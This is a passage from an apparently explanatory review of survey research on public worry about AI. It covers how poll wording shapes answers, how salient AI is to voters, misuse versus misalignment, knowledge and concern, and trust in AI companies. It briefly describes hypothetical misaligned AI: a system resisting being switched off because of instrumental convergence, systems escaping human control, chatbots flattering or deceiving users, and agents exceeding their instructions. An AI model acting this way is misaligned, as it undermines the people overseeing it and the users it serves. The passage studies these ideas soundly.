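| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Concerned or excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 9% | 37% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Effect on the US over 10 years | 39% | 18% | 35% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | Effect on society over 20 years | 40% | 16% | 31% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | More harm or more good in daily life | 53% | 34% | None reported |
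| ONS, June 2026 (Britain) | More risks or more benefits | 38% | 13% | 43% |

Much of the variation between polls comes from how many people choose a middle answer. Quinnipiac's negative share was 53% and Annenberg's was 39%, but among people who took a side, it was 61% in the Quinnipiac poll and 68% in the Annenberg survey. The two questions also differ in other ways, so the middle answer may not explain the whole gap. Dreksler and colleagues report a similar gap between two British surveys in 2023. In August, 25% expected AI's overall impact to be negative, and in October, 48% thought its risks outweighed its benefits. Worry is unlikely to have doubled in two months, and most people in the August survey had chosen neither a positive nor a negative answer.

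Surveys that ask people whether they agree with a statement can also mislead. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, about 70% agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended consequences, and 52% agreed that it will have valuable unintended outcomes. At least 21% must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, but a survey that asked about only one could have made the public seem much more optimistic or much more worried.

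The questions about human survival use the word "could", which makes agreement easier. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and someone who thinks it more likely than not can both truthfully say they are somewhat concerned, so the 73% figure doesn't measure how many Americans expect a disaster.

Extra detail seems to matter less. Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes an experiment for which Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies how people reason, recruited 403 Americans online in October 2025. They rated their concern about 16 possible problems with AI, from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). Half, chosen at random, read only a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the others also read a longer description with examples. The average rating was 0.14 points higher in the group that read the longer descriptions, a difference too small to distinguish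 from chance.

### Concern is not salience

People answering a poll about AI may not have been thinking about AI beforehand, and they can say they are worried about it without weighing it against other concerns, such as rent. To measure salience, pollsters have to ask people to compare AI with other problems or to name the problems themselves.

American voters gave very different impressions of how important AI is to them in two polls from May 2026. Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 40% called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% called it very urgent. Napolitan News Service's *In Their Own Words* (2026) reports a poll that asked voters to name the most important issue without giving them a list. The economy came first with 33%, and Iran, foreign policy and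 war together made up 24%. The remaining 43% gave other answers, including healthcare, immigration and AI, or had no opinion. If the two samples were alike, at least a third of the voters who would call AI regulation urgent would name a different issue as the most important.

The order was similar just before the midterm elections in November. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026), written for Gallup, lists the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as voters' leading priorities. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff in the spring which three issues would matter most to voters. Inflation and the cost of living were included by 93%, and AI or data centres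 by 6%. Staff may misjudge voters, but legislators who rely on their judgement have little reason to treat AI as urgent.

In Britain, the ONS let people select as many important national issues as they liked. The top three in June 2026 were the cost of living (88%), the health service (78%) and the economy (70%). AI is not among the eight issues in the published summary, but it may not have been an option. The share who selected employment rose from 31% in June 2024 to 54% in June 2026. Nearly half of British adults under 50 thought AI could put their job at risk, so some of those who selected employment may have had AI in mind.

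AI risk may have low salience partly because people see AI as a danger to others. Eom and colleagues found that 49% of Americans expected AI to be mostly or very risky for society, but only 24% expected it to be that risky for themselves. In the Clearer Thinking study, 43% were more concerned about society than about their own lives, and 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives.

Opposition to local data centres can grow without the public becoming more worried about AI in general. Between the Annenberg surveys of early spring and summer 2026, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, but the share expecting AI to be bad for the country did not rise.

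The premise is broadly right about AI's salience as of late 2026, at least compared with that of living costs and war. This would explain why advocates, who see how rarely people bring AI up, describe the public so differently from pollsters, who see how readily people agree that it is dangerous.

### Misuse comes before misalignment

People may worry about AI in general but worry little about misalignment. When Quinnipiac asked people which of two dangers concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity.

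The Clearer Thinking ratings give a similar ranking. The three biggest worries were misinformation, scams and manipulation, and authoritarian control, all of which mainly involve people using AI against other people. Job loss came fourth, concentration of power fifth, the gradual handing of control to AI systems seventh, and bias and discrimination tenth. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at everything and might act against them, came thirteenth. The suffering of AI systems came last.

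These rankings are approximate, because participants were recruited online and were not a representative sample, and many neighbouring worries were rated too closely to separate. Only the top three stood clearly above the bottom twelve. Superintelligence ranked low, but its average rating was still above "somewhat concerned", as was that of every other worry except AI suffering. The list had no separate entry for a chatbot that flatters or deceives its own user, or for an agent that exceeds its instructions, though these are the value failures people are most likely to encounter.

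When people rate dangers one at a time, they rate misalignment about as highly as the others. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 64% said that systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways would be a good reason not to develop AI that performs as well as human experts. The figure was 61% for mass unemployment and also for military surveillance and automated weapons. Respondents had just read that critics warn of significant risks, which may have raised all three figures. They could rate every danger highly, whereas Quinnipiac's respondents had to pick one. The two results are compatible if most people fear both misalignment and misuse but fear misuse more.

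Many of these answers may also express a general unease. In the Clearer Thinking study, the average correlation between any two worries was 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in all 16 worries. Someone who is afraid of scams will tend to say she is afraid of superintelligence too, even if she has never considered how it might go wrong.

A person who understands alignment well could still put misuse first, because scams and fake videos are already common and criminals may seem the more immediate danger. Others may put misuse first because they find it hard to imagine a chatbot wanting anything. In Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*, a survey of 353 American adults in September 2025, 47% said that their main AI assistant probably or definitely had no intentions, and 37% said that it had some. People who don't know that a system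 can pursue the wrong goal without having intentions in the human sense might dismiss the danger, though no poll has tested whether they do.

The second premise is mostly wrong about how worried people are about misalignment, but probably right about how much it is on their minds. When pollsters describe the danger, majorities accept that AI systems might escape control or pursue harmful goals. A third of Americans fear autonomous agents more than human misuse. No survey has measured how often people think of misalignment unprompted, but they can hardly think of it more often than they think of AI as a whole, which ranks well below the cost of living.

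## Whether people who know more about AI worry more

The third premise is that people stay calm about misaligned AI because they lack knowledge. If so, people who know more should usually worry more. Researchers have compared knowledge with worry in several groups, but they have counted very different things as knowledge, from recognising a term used in alignment research to having a job in AI.

### Experts who know the alignment terms

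The evidence most favourable to the premise comes from Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field asked how well they knew four terms from alignment research. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of capable agents to pursue certain intermediate goals whatever their final goal is. Suppose an AI system's only goal is to keep a greenhouse at 20°C. It can't do that once someone switches it off, so if it can plan ahead, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Understanding this reasoning is an important part of conceptual knowledge of alignment.

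Only 21% of the experts said they knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (The survey's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which doesn't match the detailed results.) Experts who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated" (correlation −0.23). The pattern was similar for scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts familiar with it, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI system that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

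Field suggests that experts may be sceptical more because they don't know the alignment literature than because they disagree with it. The evidence for this is limited, since a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers, and only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied. Knowing a term is also different from understanding the idea. Of the experts, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Since 63% knew little or nothing about that term, at least 14% must have accepted something like the idea without being familiar with its name.

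Field also randomly assigned each expert one of four short readings. Three warned about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that left out existential risk. The experts became slightly more concerned on average, but the differences between the readings could have been due to chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per reading, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The result still doesn't support the hope that a good explanation would remove most of the scepticism.

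### AI experts and the public

AI researchers are less worried about AI than everyone else, which is the opposite of what we would expect if technical knowledge of AI caused worry. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 people in the United States who had written papers for AI conferences or presented at them. Both surveys took place in the second half of 2024.

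| Opinion | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
| AI will be good for the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
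| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |

The experts were much more optimistic about AI as a whole but about as worried as the public about inaccuracy and bias. Bias is the item on this list closest to a value failure. People answering the first two questions had to weigh their hopes against their fears, so an expert who takes the failures seriously can still be mostly excited because she expects large benefits. Majorities of both groups also feared that the government would regulate AI too little rather than too much.

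Experts differ from the public in ways other than knowledge, including gender. Among the experts, 53% of men and 30% of women were more excited than concerned. The overall figure was 47%, which implies that roughly three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 42%, still nearly four times the public's figure, so gender explains only a small part of the gap.

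Experts also earn their living from AI, and people who like a technology are more likely to make a career of it. Where they work seems to matter too. Six in ten experts at universities had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Both groups know a great deal about AI, so a lack of technical knowledge probably doesn't explain the difference.

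*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public, most of them in Europe. In 2025, 46% of the practitioners and 83% of the public thought AI's effect on society was negative. About 30% of the public respondents worked in technology, though not in AI, and their answers did not differ significantly from those of the other public respondents. This suggests that general technical understanding is not what made the practitioners more optimistic. The sample came from university email lists, social media and a website where people swap surveys, so its percentages are a poor guide to the wider public. The practitioners were also much more pessimistic than McClain and colleagues' experts, and 51% of the practitioners expected AI's long-term effect to be negative.

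A 2018 survey of the American public, reported in Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), found that 58% of people with computer science or programming experience supported developing AI, compared with 31% of those without it. People with such experience were still more supportive after adjustment for income, education, gender and other characteristics. But people can support developing a technology and still worry about it, and the survey predates ChatGPT.

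None of these comparisons tested what people knew about alignment, and AI experts may know little about it. The experts' optimism is good evidence that technical knowledge does not by itself make people worry, but we can learn little from it about the effect of understanding alignment.

### Tests of AI literacy

A test measures knowledge better than a job title does. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) gave people multiple-choice tests of 17 or 25 questions about how AI works, where companies use it and how to use it well. They then measured receptivity, meaning how inclined people are to use AI. People with lower scores tended to be more receptive. Most people expect the opposite, and all 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

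In one study by Tully and colleagues, 1,006 Americans said whether they would prefer a person or an AI system to carry out five tasks, such as writing a recipe, training new employees or making up a funny story. People who scored lower on knowledge of AI were more willing to choose AI, and the published statistics imply a correlation of about −0.32 between score and willingness. The researchers suggest this is because people who know little about AI find it magical. On their account, someone who doesn't know that software can produce a joke from patterns in text is awed by a machine that seems to have a sense of humour, and so wants to use it. When the tasks didn't seem to need distinctly human qualities, people with higher scores were more receptive to AI.

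Being eager to use AI isn't the same as being unworried about it, so the greater eagerness of the people who know least doesn't necessarily support the deficit claim, though advocates could take it that way. In another study, 1,000 people also rated their fear that AI will "turn against humans", make people obsolete, or cost them their humanity or their ability to connect with each other. Those who scored low on AI knowledge were more afraid, but also slightly more receptive to AI. They found it more awe-inspiring and more frightening, and thought it less capable.

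This is weak evidence against the third premise. Each extra correct answer on the 17-question test was associated with 0.09 points less fear on a seven-point scale, so someone who got 15 right would score, on average, 0.45 points lower on fear than someone who got 10 right. The tests covered AI in general, and a person could do well on them without knowing why a trained system might resist being switched off.

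### Self-rated knowledge and experience

Studies that ask people to rate their own knowledge of AI have mostly found no link with worry. In the Clearer Thinking study of 403 Americans, Travis M. reports a correlation of −0.06 between self-rated knowledge of AI and average concern about 16 problems, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The true figure for similar people probably lies between about −0.16 and 0.04, so a strong relationship in either direction is unlikely. The researchers also checked for a curved relationship, such as worry rising or falling sharply beyond some level of knowledge, and found none. However, only ten participants called themselves experts and only one claimed to know nothing, which is too few to learn much about either extreme.

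A German study had a similar result for a more specific use of AI. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, had 488 people read a story in which a tenant and a landlord each ask a chatbot for legal advice, fail to agree, and go to a court where an AI system mediates without a human judge. Participants then said whether the benefits outweighed the risks, once for the chatbot advice and once for the AI mediation. Their self-rated knowledge of AI made no statistically significant difference to either answer. Participants who thought AI systems give fair, unbiased and trustworthy recommendations were clearly more likely to say the benefits outweighed the risks.

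The German result doesn't directly show whether people who know more about AI worry more, because Kieslich and colleagues measured how people weighed AI's benefits against its risks. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may worry about AI legal advice and still think it's worth the risk. The study's statistical model also controlled for how fair people thought AI was. If knowledge changes attitudes partly by changing how fair AI seems, that adjustment would hide some of its effect.

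Self-ratings are also a poor guide to what people know, as the Bryson Gillette survey suggested, so some of these null results may come from poor measurement.

*Adopting AI* (2023), a study of support for autonomous systems, combined knowledge of AI and experience of using it into one measure, and found that the measure's apparent effect came mostly from experience. People who had used AI more were more supportive of most of these systems, though not of autonomous weapons. Answers to the knowledge questions did not predict greater support for any of them. Frequent use is not a sign of knowledge, however. In a sample of 401 people, Tully and colleagues found that people with low knowledge scores reported using AI tools more often than those with high scores.

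### Named risks and concrete cases

The same person can seem worried or relaxed depending on how researchers present a risk. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, surveyed 139 students, 116 of them studying computer science or data science. The students first rated their concern about 12 named risks, such as "bias" and "privacy", from 1 to 5. They then read descriptions of ten uses of AI, such as a smart-home assistant that learns its owner's habits, and rated how risky each was. These descriptions did not name the risk.

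The average rating was 3.70 for the named risks and 2.98 for the concrete cases. Concern about privacy and data security fell from 3.98 to 3.14 when the students considered the smart-home assistant. The results also differed by subject:

| Students | Named risks | Concrete cases |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 3.98 | 3.14 |
| Data science | 3.69 | 2.83 |
| Other subjects | 3.15 | 3.11 |

Computing and data students were significantly more concerned than the others about the named risks, but the groups did not differ significantly on the concrete cases. The computing and data students were also more willing to adopt the systems. Students of other subjects rated autonomous weapons 2.74 by name but 3.61 in a case where drones respond to threats automatically. Computer science students' ratings fell from 4.08 to 3.54 between the same two questions.

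Yu and colleagues call this "risk underappreciation" and blame overconfidence among technically trained students, which may be too harsh. "Privacy" covers everything from a thermostat that collects data to mass government surveillance, so a student can reasonably be very concerned about privacy and only moderately concerned about one household gadget. The concrete cases had no correct rating, so a lower rating doesn't prove that a student missed the danger. The study also included only 23 students of other subjects, some of whom joined through friends.

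The study shows that students who have taken a course can be more concerned about a list of risks without rating a particular system as riskier. The course may have raised their concern, or it may have attracted students who were already concerned. A researcher who used only the list would have concluded that students with more AI training worry more, but one who used only the cases would have found no difference.

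### Whether the results conflict

Laid side by side, the findings look contradictory:

| Source | Measure of knowledge | Measure of worry | Those who know more are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Familiarity with alignment terms | Rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated | More worried |
| McClain and colleagues | Being an AI expert | More concerned than excited | Less worried |
| Tully and colleagues | Test of AI literacy | Fear of AI | Slightly less worried |
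| Travis M. | Self-rating | Average concern about 16 problems | About equally worried |
| Kieslich and colleagues | Self-rating | Risks of legal AI against benefits | About equally worried |
| Yu and colleagues | Subject of study | Named risks | More worried |
| Yu and colleagues | Subject of study | Concrete cases | About equally worried |

Most of these findings can be true at once, because the surveys record different opinions that one person can consistently hold. For example, an engineer who builds machine-learning software might never have heard of instrumental convergence, expect AI to speed up medical research and worry a great deal about biased loan decisions. In McClain and colleagues' survey, she would count as excited about AI and highly concerned about bias. In Field's, she would be among the experts who don't know such terms, and she might well think that catastrophic risks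 are overstated.

Field's results are in some tension with those of Tully and colleagues, because both asked about something like AI turning against people. The two kinds of knowledge may affect different fears. Learning that a chatbot has no hidden feelings may calm someone who imagines a machine that hates her, but learning about instrumental convergence may alarm her again, because the argument applies even to a machine that hates no one. This is a guess, and no study here tested both kinds of knowledge in the same people.

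*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) notes that researchers increasingly consider understanding AI's limitations and risks a crucial part of AI literacy. If a literacy test included questions about AI's dangers, people who had learned about them out of worry would score higher. The choice of questions could therefore determine whether AI-literate people appear more or less worried.

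The evidence so far suggests that general knowledge of AI does not make people more worried about it, and may go with slightly less worry. This roughly matches research on science in general, where people who know more tend to have slightly more favourable attitudes. Knowledge of alignment concepts may be different, but the main evidence is one small survey of experts who rated their own familiarity with a few terms. No study reviewed here tested the general public's knowledge of these concepts and compared it with their level of concern.

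Majorities of Americans say they are concerned about AI, although most don't know how a chatbot learns to write. The public is also more worried overall than the experts, who do know. This is a simpler problem for the premise, which is supposed to explain why the public is unconcerned. A lack of understanding might still explain why people put misuse ahead of misalignment, or why AI seldom comes to mind unprompted, but none of these studies measured either of those things.

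### Why a correlation would not settle it

Suppose a better survey did find that people who understand alignment worry more. They might still have other reasons for worrying. Take an invented town of 1,000 people, of whom 200 distrust technology firms. Among these 200, 60% worry about AI and 50% have read about alignment, because they like to read criticism of the firms. Among the other 800, 30% worry and 20% have read about alignment. Within each group, reading makes no difference at all:

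| Group | Readers | Readers who worry | Non-readers | Non-readers who worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust technology firms | 100 | 60 (60%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Everyone else | 160 | 48 (30%) | 640 | 192 (30%) |
| Whole town | 260 | 108 (42%) | 740 | 252 (34%) |

A survey of the whole town would find that 42% of readers worry, compared with 34% of non-readers. The gap arises because people who distrust the firms are more likely both to read about alignment and to worry, a problem statisticians call confounding. A pollster who saw only the gap might wrongly conclude that reading about alignment makes people worry. The correlation in this town is about 0.07, similar in size to several of the real correlations above.

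The mix of experts surveyed could account for Field's result. About 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship. Their work requires them to know terms such as "instrumental convergence", and they usually chose it because they were concerned about AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics. Given the spread of the answers, the correlation between being a safety researcher and calling the risks overstated was about −0.42. The survey does not report the correlation between being a safety researcher and knowing the term "instrumental convergence", but 0.55 seems plausible. If that is right, then even if knowing the term made no difference among safety researchers or among everyone else, its overall correlation with calling the risks overstated would be −0.42 × 0.55, or −0.23,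 the same as Field found.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing people who are alike in other ways. When Tully and colleagues compared 27 countries, those with more AI skills were less receptive to AI, but they also tended to be richer and better educated. Adjusting for a United Nations index of income, education and life expectancy weakened the relationship by about 40%.

This only works for causes that researchers have measured, and there are many possible causes. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) surveyed 1,330 American adults for *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* and found that concern about AI varied with trust in science, experience with tools such as ChatGPT, gender, and whether people preferred caution or unrestricted innovation. Any of these could also affect how much a person reads about alignment.

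Confounding can hide a real effect as well as create a false one. In a second invented town, 300 of the 1,000 residents love technology. Of these, 60% have read about alignment, compared with 20% of the other 700. This time, reading raises the share who worry by ten percentage points in each group, from 10% to 20% among the enthusiasts and from 40% to 50% among everyone else. But across the whole town, 33% of readers worry, compared with 35% of non-readers, because enthusiasts worry less and are more likely to have read about alignment. The null results in the Clearer Thinking and German studies therefore don't prove that knowledge has no effect.

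Worry can also lead people to learn. A man who sees a frightening news report about a rogue AI agent may then look up alignment. The totals in the first town fit this explanation just as well. Of the 360 residents who worry, 30% (108) have read about alignment, compared with 24% of the 640 who don't worry. Nobody can tell from a single survey whether the worry or the reading came first.

Before the Harvard talk on existential risk, 93% of the attendees in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll with the same wording. A survey of the attendees a month later would have found them both well informed and worried, but most of them were already worried when they arrived.

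The newcomers' estimates of the risk rose most. They had not started lower than people who already knew the arguments, so a lower starting point does not explain the larger rise. After the talk, the attendees with the most prior knowledge tended to give lower estimates than the newcomers. The arguments may have the most effect when people first hear them, or people who know the subject well may also have heard the counterarguments. Following the same people for longer would help to distinguish between these explanations.

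## How trust, dread and values shape perceived risk

Most Americans worry about AI, but most don't know how a chatbot learns to write, so much of their worry must come from something other than technical knowledge. Psychologists began looking for other sources of worry in the 1970s, when people were arguing about nuclear power and chemicals. They found that people judge a technology by the kind of danger it poses, how they feel about it, and whether they trust the people in charge of it.

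### Rating hazards

In the psychometric approach, researchers ask people to rate many hazards on numerical scales and identify which characteristics go with high perceived risk. In the original 1978 study, people rated 30 activities and technologies. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* lists the nine characteristics the study covered: whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon it causes harm, whether the people exposed understand it, whether scientists understand it, whether people can control it, how new it is, whether it kills many people at once, whether people dread it, and how severe its consequences are.

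Slovic and Weber (2002), in *Perception of Risk Posed by Extreme Events*, reproduce rankings of the 30 hazards by three groups of laypeople and a group of experts. Some of the ranks, with 1 as the riskiest, are:

| Hazard | Experts | Club members | Students | League of Women Voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Smoking | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| X-rays | 7 | 24 | 17 | 22 |
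| Swimming | 10 | 17 | 30 | 19 |
| Nuclear power | 20 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The experts' judgements closely followed each hazard's annual death toll. Laypeople could estimate those deaths fairly well when asked, but their ratings of risk depended more on other factors, such as the threat to future generations. Slovic and Weber conclude that many disputes between experts and the public come from different definitions of risk. Better information about death rates would not settle those disputes.

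Many characteristics of risks go together. For example, people tend to see voluntary risks as controllable and well known. Factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions behind many correlated ratings, reduces these characteristics to two main factors. "Dread risk" combines lack of control, fear, fatal and catastrophic consequences, and an unfair division of risks and benefits. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power score highest on it. "Unknown risk" describes hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood and slow to do harm. Chemical and DNA technologies score high on it. Some studies add a third factor, the number of people exposed. Dread matters most. The more dread a hazard arouses, the riskier laypeople think it is and the more strictly they want governments to regulate it.

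Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, draw on earlier studies to describe AI as high in novelty and low in perceived controllability, which puts it towards the worrying end of both factors. The Basel Risk Norms, described in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, contain ratings of 1,004 sources of risk on nine psychometric scales. AI is one of these sources, so researchers can compare it directly with nuclear energy or vaccination.

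A single position for AI may not mean much, however, because the word covers very different things. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* points out that people may not see AI as a hazard at all. Two value failures could also land far apart. The placements below are a rough judgement and do not come from a survey:

| Characteristic | A chatbot that flatters its user | An AI system that escapes human control |
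|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Mostly | No |
| Controllable | Seems so | No |
| Catastrophic | No | Possibly |
| Observable | Hardly | Perhaps not until late |
| New | Fairly | Yes |

If these ideas are about right, people will probably fear loss of control when a pollster describes it but care little about flattery, which is hard to notice and causes no dread. A lesson on alignment could make flattery easier to understand without making it frightening.

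The old contrast between experts and the public also works less well for AI. Experts could consult death rates for cars and X-rays, but no such figures exist for misaligned AI. An AI researcher who thinks the danger is small must rely on theory, experiments and judgement, and her feelings about the technology may influence that judgement too.

### When a feeling does the judging

People often see technologies they find useful as safer, and those they find risky as less useful. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes this as a consistent pattern in research on gene technology, nuclear energy and climate change. Yet a technology with greater benefits can also have greater risks. A powerful drug, for example, may do more good than a weak one and also have worse side effects.

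The usual explanation is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people consult their general feeling about something instead of weighing its risks and benefits separately. People who like a technology judge its benefits high and its risks low, and people who dislike it do the reverse. Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson tested this in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits* (2000). When they gave people information only about a technology's benefits, judgements of its risks tended to change too. The inverse relationship between judged risks and benefits also became stronger when people had to answer quickly.

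A frightening article about alignment could work in the same way. It might leave a reader with a bad feeling that makes her more worried about misaligned AI and less hopeful about AI in medicine, even if she did not follow the explanation. A researcher who measured only her worry would wrongly attribute it to her understanding of alignment.

Feelings do not settle everything, though. The 2026 surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center separate people by how often they had used AI in the past month:

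| Opinion | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be bad for the US over 10 years | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| AI will be good for medical research | 31% | 52% | 72% |
| AI will be bad for privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users were much more hopeful about AI in general and about its use in medicine, but they were just as worried about privacy. This suggests that a general warmth toward AI did not determine all their answers. (The medical question comes from the spring survey, and the questions about AI in general and privacy come from the summer one.) Weimer (2026), in *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*, also reports mixed views. Three-quarters of Americans think AI can't make ethical decisions, yet a majority agree that it will open up new possibilities and relieve suffering.

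### Trust as a substitute for knowledge

Most people cannot check for themselves whether a reactor or a modified crop is safe. The Swiss psychologist Michael Siegrist proposed that they rely on trust in the people and institutions that manage it. In his model, which he first tested on gene technology, people who trust the managers expect more benefit and less risk, and those two expectations determine whether they accept the technology.

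One can write the model as a sum of two paths:

effect of trust on acceptance = (trust → benefit × benefit → acceptance) + (trust → risk × risk → acceptance)

Suppose that one extra standard deviation of trust raises perceived benefit by 0.5 standard deviations and lowers perceived risk by 0.4. Suppose also that acceptance rises by 0.6 for each standard deviation of perceived benefit and falls by 0.3 for each standard deviation of perceived risk. The extra trust then raises acceptance by (0.5 × 0.6) + (−0.4 × −0.3), or 0.42. Perceived benefit accounts for 0.30 of that, so in this invented example a loss of trust would reduce acceptance mainly by making people see less benefit in the technology.

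In *Perception of Hazards* (2000), Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found that, across a range of hazards, trust in the authorities was strongly correlated with perceived risk and benefit only when people knew little about the hazard. The inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit also weakened once the researchers accounted for trust, which suggests that trust is one source of the general feeling behind the affect heuristic.

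A recent experiment with AI found a similar result. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people use versions of a financial advice system that differed in how human they seemed. They measured cognitive trust, which is the belief that an adviser is able and reliable, and affective trust, which comes from warmth and apparent care. People who found the adviser more human-like trusted it more in both ways, and through that trust they saw its advice as less risky to follow. Human-likeness reduced perceived risk through cognitive trust among people who knew little about finance, but it was associated with higher perceived risk among those who knew a lot.

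Knowledge therefore changed how people responded to a friendly manner, but it was knowledge of finance, similar to Daniel's experience of running a café, rather than knowledge of AI. The causal claim is also uncertain, because the researchers controlled the adviser's design but only measured how human it seemed and how much people trusted it. Someone who already thought the advice was safe may have trusted the adviser for that reason.

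Siegrist's model has an awkward consequence for the deficit claim. If trust counts most where people know least, and the public knows little about alignment, then its views on the danger should depend heavily on what it thinks of AI companies. Such views can be perfectly reasonable. As a rough approximation:

chance of harm = chance that a system has a dangerous fault × chance that the company releases it anyway

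A bank clerk who has never heard of alignment can't estimate the chance that an AI system has a dangerous fault, but she may have evidence about whether the company would stop a faulty one. She can ask whether the company has admitted past failures, whether it lets outsiders inspect its tests, and how much money it would lose by delaying a release. If one system in ten has a dangerous fault and the company stops 90% of the faulty ones, the chance of harm is 1%, but it rises to 5% if the company stops only half. So she has good reason to worry more about a careless company, even if she has learned nothing new about the technology.

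In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and concluded that trust in institutions can substitute for confidence in the AI systems they use. For example, a patient may trust software that reads scans because she trusts the hospital.

### What people think of AI companies

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot of trust. In the same poll, 86% wanted to require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, as we would expect if people doubt that companies will be careful voluntarily.

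Distrust has also grown as people have made up their minds. Quinnipiac University Poll asked in April 2025 and again in March 2026 whether the people and organisations leading AI development represent respondents' interests:

| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| They represent my interests | 5% | 5% |
| They do not | 37% | 47% |
| I don't know enough to say | 54% | 46% |

Almost all of the net change was from "don't know enough" to "do not". But nearly half of Americans still felt unable to judge. This is a problem for the bank clerk's method too, because people need some information about a company to distrust it for good reasons.

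Trust in business more generally has changed less steadily. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% of Americans trusted businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%. In the same report, 70% of Americans called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. The public's overall trust changed little as more people came to feel informed.

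### The parties change places

Party loyalties have begun to shape who trusts whom. Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans in 2024 and February 2026 how confident they were that the government would regulate AI effectively and that companies would develop and use it responsibly. These are the shares with little or no confidence:

| Little or no confidence in | Year | Republicans | Democrats | All adults |
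|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | 2024 | 70% | 54% | 62% |
| US government | 2026 | 61% | 74% | 67% |
| US companies | 2024 | 60% | 59% | 59% |
| US companies | 2026 | 53% | 65% | 59% |

The overall figure for companies did not change, because Republicans became more confident while Democrats became less so. On the government, the parties swapped positions after control of the White House changed. Knowledge of alignment can't easily explain this, because it would have had to rise considerably among Democrats and fall among Republicans within two years.

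Reputations followed a similar course. According to Axios (2026), OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. But Anthropic's gap was only one point, even though it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. If people were simply siding with or against the president, Democrats might have rated Anthropic much more highly than Republicans did.

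The Republican gains may not last. Gallup found that Republicans' trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, the largest fall of any political group, though they remained the most trusting. The two findings are compatible because Gottfried and colleagues' comparison starts a year earlier and also covers companies that develop AI.

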